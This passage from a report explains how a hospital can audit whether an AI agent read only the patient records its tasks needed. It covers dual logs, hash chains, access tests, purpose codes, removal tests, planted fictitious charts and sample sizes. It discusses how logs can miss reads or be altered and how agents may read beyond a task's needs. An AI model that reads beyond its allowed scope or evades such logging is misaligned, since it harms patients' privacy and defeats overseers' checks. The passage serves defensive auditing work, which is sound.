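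Queries are better recorded by the database or record system that returns the data than by the agent's software, because that system can record every read that goes through it, whatever the agent's software reports. This fits existing practice. According to HL7, the application that responds to a query often creates the AuditEvent.

A log kept by the record system has its own gaps. It doesn't show which queries served the cardiologist's question unless the agent's credentials include the task number, the person and the purpose. It also doesn't show what reached the model. Scout, for instance, fetches chart data in advance, so the log might list pages that were never passed to a model. If the application keeps a copy and uses it again an hour later, the log won't include the second use.

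Hospitals therefore need both logs, with the same task number in each. The source log is better evidence of what left the record system, and the agent's log also records the request and what entered the agent's context. Software can compare the two every night. A read that appears in the source log but not in the agent's log needs an explanation, such as early fetching, a fault or somebody using the agent's credentials directly.

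Both should go to a separate system that the agent's team can't edit, as Duke arranged for Scout's prompts and responses. To make changes easier to detect, each entry can include a hash computed from its own content and the previous entry's hash. If someone alters the blocked search in the sample log, its hash and those of the two later calls no longer match. This works only if someone outside the team holds a copy of the latest hash, because otherwise the team could recalculate the whole chain. Hashing also can't reveal a call that no system recorded.

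The hospital has to decide what happens when the log is unavailable. For billing and research, the record system can withhold data until it can write the entry. In an emergency, a delayed potassium value could do more harm than a delayed log entry, so the system could return the data immediately, store the entry locally and send it when the log is working again.

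## What an auditor can verify

An auditor can test in an afternoon whether a hospital's agent can open the charts of patients other than the one whose case it is handling. It is much harder to check whether the agent needed everything it read, because even complete logs don't show what would have happened if it had read less.

| Claim | How to check it | What the check can establish |
|---|---|---|
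| The agent could not reach other patients' charts | Try to open them with the agent's credentials, and inspect the settings | Close to proof, for the routes and dates tested |
| The agent read only these records | Examine the record system's own logs | Strong evidence, if the logs are complete |
| The agent read them for treatment | Compare the reads with appointments, orders and other facts | That treatment is a plausible purpose |
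| The agent needed to read them | Repeat the task with less data | An estimate, for tasks with a clear right answer |

### Testing what the agent could reach

The auditor can use the agent's credentials to try to open records that should be closed to it, such as another patient's chart, or a psychiatric note during a billing task. Any success disproves the claim that the agent can't reach those records, but repeated refusals don't quite prove it, because the agent may have a route the auditor didn't try. It might reach the same note through the search index, its own memory, or a service account behind one of its tools.

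The auditor therefore has to inspect the settings too. Duke's testers failed to extract data across patients, but the review found a weakness in how the standalone version of Scout controlled access. Inspection alone is not enough either, since Copilot summarized confidential emails even for customers whose settings were correct.

If the access rules are short and explicit, software can check them exhaustively. A solver like the one in Progent could determine whether the rules permit any call that opens a second patient's chart, including calls the auditor would never have thought of. This check assumes that the tools work as described.

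All of this evidence applies to a particular day. If the hospital claims that the agent has been confined to one chart at a time since January, the auditor also needs a history of every change to the agent's credentials and tools. Without that history, the hospital could widen access for a weekend to fix a fault, narrow it again and still pass the test on Monday.

### Checking what the agent read

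Software can compare every read in the record system's log with the limits set for the task. It can check millions of entries, so the auditor doesn't need a sample. But the log must be complete to show that the agent read only the permitted records, because any gap could hide a read outside those limits.

To test the log for gaps, the auditor can run several hundred test tasks, keep a separate record of what the tools returned, and check that each read appears in the log. The tasks should vary in type, because Copilot's audit records omitted the file name only in some cases, and a test that used one kind of request could easily have missed the fault.

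A test run today reveals little about earlier months. For those, the auditor can look for indirect signs of unlogged access, such as an answer that cites a document the log doesn't show the agent reading. This can't reveal an unlogged read that left no trace in the answer, because the auditor then has nothing to compare with the log.

### Why a purpose code is not proof

A log may list "treatment" as the purpose of every query. According to *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015), purposes in access policies are usually identifiers with no defined meaning. A computer can check that "treatment" is a permitted purpose, but it can't check that anybody is treating the patient.

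A lawsuit filed on January 13, 2026 shows how much can depend on such a code. Epic, whose record system Duke uses, and four health care organizations sued Health Gorilla, which connects others to national networks for exchanging medical records, and several of its customers. The plaintiffs allege that the customers obtained nearly 300,000 records by claiming to treat the patients and then used them for other purposes, such as marketing them to lawyers looking for clients, according to TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla*. According to Keeler's summary of the complaint in *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, network participants must answer treatment requests automatically and in real time. A company that passes the initial vetting can therefore obtain records from thousands of providers by using the right code.

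Health Gorilla rejects the allegations. It says it suspended the disputed connections as soon as it learned of Epic's concerns, and that Epic is trying to limit competition. In February, it asked the court to dismiss the case. In March, the plaintiffs opposed dismissing their claims against Health Gorilla and two other defendants, RavillaMed and LlamaLab, according to MLex's *Health Gorilla, others must face US claims over access to health data* (2026).

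Another defendant, GuardDog Telehealth, conceded in a court filing that it had planned to care for patients with chronic illnesses, "but that did not happen", and that it had instead supplied medical records to law firms (MedCity News' *Why The Epic-Health Gorilla Case Just Got Juicier*). Days later, its co-owner said that the patients had signed authorizations and that the services had been for treatment after all. Health Gorilla says GuardDog described its services as treatment in 21 recorded meetings. If the filing and Health Gorilla's account are both accurate, GuardDog misstated its purpose in those meetings as well as in its requests.

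The Sequoia Project's *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla* lists the case as pending, with a permanent injunction against GuardDog. In June, Epic dropped its claims against SelfRx, which it had accused of retrieving over 100,000 records. SelfRx says it doesn't know who took them, according to Olsen's *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* (2026). The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2026), filed on August 7, brought together related class actions by patients in a Florida court. The panel said it intended to add Epic's suit, although the parties could object.

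Epic's evidence about RavillaMed is more useful to an auditor than the codes. The complaint alleges that RavillaMed took more than 17,000 records from Epic's customers in August 2025 and another 10,000 in October, but sent far fewer back. Clinics normally produce their own records when they treat patients, so Epic considers this pattern a warning sign, though other companies might have innocent reasons for a similar one. Epic also alleges that defendants added clinically useless documents to the networks to appear to be treating patients, so this kind of evidence can be faked too.

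An agent's purpose code may be even weaker evidence, because the software may enter "treatment" by default. So the auditor has to look outside the log for facts that fit the stated purpose.

### Looking for a link between reader and patient

Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, turned this search into a method. They observed that a hospital's database usually contains the reason somebody opened a chart. If Dr. Dave opened Alice's chart and the database lists an appointment between them, the appointment explains the access. Formally, an explanation is a path through the database from the patient in a log entry to the user in the same entry. An appointment between Alice and another doctor doesn't explain Dave's access unless the path continues from that doctor to Dave, for instance because they work in the same department.

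One study tested how many accesses to patient records simple explanations could account for, using a week of data from the University of Michigan's hospitals. The data covered about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. Four explanations covered 90% of accesses: the patient had an appointment with the user, had a visit with the user, had a document written by the user, or had a chart the user had opened before.

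Most of that coverage came from repeat accesses. Appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11% of first accesses, because these records usually name the doctor in charge but not the nurses. The researchers then used software to infer, from the charts employees had in common, which of them work together. With these groups, they could explain over 94% of all accesses on the last day of the week. At that rate, a hospital with 4.5 million accesses a week would still have up to 270,000 unexplained.

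An earlier access to a record is a weak explanation for a later one. If an employee looks up a neighbor out of curiosity on Monday, that access would "explain" another look on Tuesday. An auditor of agents should not count repeat access as an explanation, because an agent that searches again for every follow-up question would constantly produce such explanations.

An agent has no appointments with patients, so to explain why it opened a record, an auditor has to trace a path from the patient to the appointment, to the cardiologist, to the task the cardiologist started, and then to the agent. The auditor can do this only if the log links each of the agent's calls to a task and the person who started it. Groups inferred from shared patients can't replace those links, because an agent that works for every department shares patients with almost everybody.

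That path explains why the agent opened the chart, but not why it opened a particular note. For an agent, the auditor also needs a link from the request to each record. In the potassium example, the laboratory result matches the test the cardiologist named, and the tool's warning about a newer document led the agent to the scanned letter. A psychiatric note might be linked only because it contains the word "potassium", which explains why the search found it but is a poor reason for reading all of it.

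More recent work has not removed the method's limits. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) lists three weaknesses of early research on access logs: the logs had too little context, the studies focused on single providers, and validated measures were lacking. The single-provider focus matters in a case like Epic's, where any appointment book the requester has is at another company.

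### Purpose as part of a plan

A link shows that a legitimate purpose was available, but the agent may have been acting for a different one. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) give a stricter definition in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, where an action is for a purpose, roughly, if it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose. They model planning with a modified Markov decision process, which specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of each action's results, and how well each result serves the purpose. The auditor works out the best plans, leaving out redundant actions, and compares them with the logged actions.

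Suppose that finding the latest potassium value is worth 1 point, and that we subtract 0.01 for each record read to account for the loss of privacy. A query of the laboratory table has a 90% chance of settling the question, so its expected gain is 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89. If the query fails, a newer scanned letter has an 80% chance, for an expected gain of 0.79. Reading a psychiatric note that can't contain the value has a gain of −0.01. The best plan is to query the laboratory table and open the letter only if the query fails. If an agent also read the note, that step did not serve this purpose.

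In an exploratory search, nobody is sure what the note contains. Suppose both other sources have failed, and doctors sometimes copy laboratory values into psychiatric notes. Reading the note is worthwhile if the chance of finding the value there is above 1%. Given the same log, an auditor who puts the chance at 2% would accept the read, and one who puts it at 0.5% would reject it. If the model assigns no penalty to reading, any chance above zero is enough, and for a question like "why is this patient always tired?", almost every page of the chart has some chance of helping.

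A hospital could estimate these chances by counting how often its agent has found a laboratory value in a psychiatric note. That would make the auditor's verdict less arbitrary for common requests, but it wouldn't help with a request nobody has made before.

The same reads may also fit several purposes. A resident who has an agent look up a patient's potassium and kidney function might be adjusting a drug or screening the patient for a trial. The auditor can sometimes rule out treatment, for example if the agent collected the same two values from 400 patients the resident has never seen. For a single patient under the resident's care, the log fits both purposes equally well.

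### Removing a record to see whether the task needed it

To test whether the agent needed a record, the auditor can remove it, run the task again and compare the answers. If the answer is still correct, the agent apparently didn't need the record. This works well if, for example, the task is to find a potassium value that appears once in the chart, and the agent also read a note about a sore knee.

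An auditor can check whether an agent needed each record by removing one record at a time and rerunning the task. This test fails if a discharge letter repeats the value from the laboratory table. The agent can still answer if either record is removed, so both appear unnecessary, but it can't answer if both are removed. To be certain, the auditor would have to test every combination of records, which for 20 records means over a million runs instead of 20.

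The test also goes wrong when the correct answer is that something is absent. If a doctor asks whether a patient has ever reacted to penicillin and the answer is no, the auditor can remove any or all of the notes without changing the answer. But the agent had to look through the notes to answer responsibly.

The removal test also relies on hindsight, so it penalizes an agent for opening two letters before finding the value in the third. A fairer test would check whether a narrower choice was available at each step, given only what the agent knew beforehand, such as the letters' dates and types.

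A language model's answers also vary from run to run, so one changed answer may be due to chance. Each run processes the patient's data again, so running the test on thousands of real charts would work against data minimization. The removal test is better suited to kinds of data than to single reads, as in the comparison of leave questions with and without sick notes.

### Searching for the smallest sufficient disclosure

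*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, October 2025) offers a way to test combinations without trying all of them. The study looked for the least personal information a user could put in a prompt and still get an equally useful answer. Its software marks sensitive details, such as names, places and times, and can keep each one, make it more general ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") or remove it.

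The search has two stages. The software first changes one detail at a time. If generalizing the detail and removing it both make the answer worse, the detail has to stay. The software then starts from the most restricted version that remains and restores details step by step, trying more private versions first, until it finds one that gives an acceptable answer. This solves the problem of duplicates, because the search would start without either copy of the potassium value, fail, and restore one of them.

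The researchers applied this to 533 prompts and nine models. These are some of the results for open-ended requests:

| Model that answers | Details removed | Details made general | Details kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

How much data is necessary therefore depends on the model. The smallest model needed about 12 times as many details in their original form as GPT-5. A hospital shouldn't be able to justify reading more of a chart by choosing a weak model, so an auditor would have to compare the hospital's agent with a reasonably good alternative.

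Models were poor at predicting the minimum disclosure a task needed. When asked to choose which details to keep, they mostly disclosed more than the search had found necessary for GPT-5, often by generalizing details they could have removed. An auditor should not rely on simply asking a model which records a task required.

The search result isn't a perfect standard either. The search did not always find the true minimum, since some of the models' predictions hid more than the search result did and still produced an acceptable answer. The model that ranked versions by privacy agreed with human judgments only 71% of the time, and another model judged whether open-ended answers were good enough. Zhou and colleagues call determining what is truly necessary an open research problem.

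The research also used prompts that people had written, which are much shorter than a medical chart. Ten details allow up to 59,049 versions of a prompt, and a chart contains far more than ten. An auditor could reduce the number of versions to test by grouping records into, for example, laboratory results, medications, letters, psychiatric notes and other notes. Five groups, each either included or left out, give only 32 versions. The tests would produce a rule about which groups a type of task needs, but the auditor would still have to know the right answer in advance.

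### Planting records and accesses

An auditor can avoid many of these problems by writing fictitious patient charts. A chart might contain one potassium result in the laboratory table and an unrelated psychiatric note with a unique phrase. The auditor then gives the agent an ordinary request for the latest potassium value. If the phrase appears in what the tools returned, the agent read a note that the auditor knows the task didn't require. Lee and colleagues' canaries worked similarly.

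The fake records should belong to fictitious patients, since a false note in a real chart could mislead a doctor. Invented charts tend to be tidy, which makes the test less realistic. Like the benchmarks, the test can't show how often a narrow search would be enough in real charts.

Auditors can also test their methods by adding fake accesses to a copy of the log. Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with an equal number of fake accesses, each pairing a random employee with a random patient. A good method should explain the real accesses and leave the fake ones unexplained. They measured precision, the share of explained accesses that were real. If a method explains 900 real accesses and 60 fake ones, its precision is 900 / 960, or about 94%. Precision stayed above 90% with the coworker groups they preferred.

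Random pairs are easy to spot, however, because only about 0.03% of all possible pairs of employees and patients appeared in the real log. A curious employee is more likely to look up a colleague or a neighbor, and a colleague may well be a patient of the same department. Planted cases for an agent should resemble plausible mistakes, such as opening a psychiatric note during a laboratory lookup for the right patient. If human reviewers find 40 of 50 such cases, the auditor knows that the reviewers miss about one in five.

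### What a clean sample leaves open

Software can check every log entry against written limits, but people have to judge whether an agent clearly didn't need to read a record that the limits allowed. They can do this only for a sample of entries.

Scout handled roughly 80,000 tasks in eleven months. Suppose reviewers examine 300 of them, chosen at random, and find no violations. If the true rate of violations were *p*, the chance of drawing 300 tasks without a violation would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, which still allows about 800 tasks with violations. More generally, if a random sample of *n* tasks contains no violations, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 / *n*.

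Lowering that limit would require a much larger sample. Reviewers would have to examine more than 20,000 tasks and find no violations to show that no more than 10 of the 80,000 tasks contained one. A single violation among the original 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, or more than 1,200 tasks.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every violation. If they miss one in five, the limit for a clean sample rises from 1% to about 1.2%, or roughly 1,000 tasks. It also assumes that the sample is random. If the hospital picks the 300 tasks, or if the log omits some tasks, the calculation no longer holds.

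A random sample also contains few tasks of the rarer kinds. Research made up 2.1% of Scout's tasks, so a sample of 300 would include about six. Research tasks are worth sampling separately because their limits are stricter. If a random sample of 300 of Scout's 1,714 research tasks contained no violations, it is likely that no more than about 17 of the 1,714 would contain one.

### What an audit report could certify

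Here is what an auditor might write about an imaginary hospital whose agent handled 80,000 tasks in six months:

From January 1 to June 30, the agent's settings confined it to the chart the user had open. On the test dates, all 400 attempts to use its credentials to open another chart failed. The record system logged all 300 test reads. Software compared every logged read with the written limits for its task and found none outside them. For 97% of tasks, hospital records link the user to the patient through an appointment, an order, a claim or an approved study. Reviewers found no clearly unnecessary reading in 300 randomly chosen tasks. Allowing for the share of planted cases they missed, we estimate with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.2% of tasks contained any such reading. On 200 fictitious charts, the agent opened an irrelevant note nine times.

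The written limits should be attached, because "none outside them" means little if the limits let the agent read the entire record. A privacy officer should investigate the 3% of tasks without a link, though they are not necessarily improper.

The evidence shows only that the reads were plausibly for treatment, so the auditor should not certify that every read was. The auditor also should not certify that the agent read the minimum necessary in each task. For a narrow and common request, such as the latest potassium value, the auditor's report could say that tests on fictitious charts support the limits the hospital chose. For a request such as "help me prepare for this afternoon's clinic", the report could state how many records the agent typically opened and how often it widened its search, but leave open whether all of that reading was necessary.
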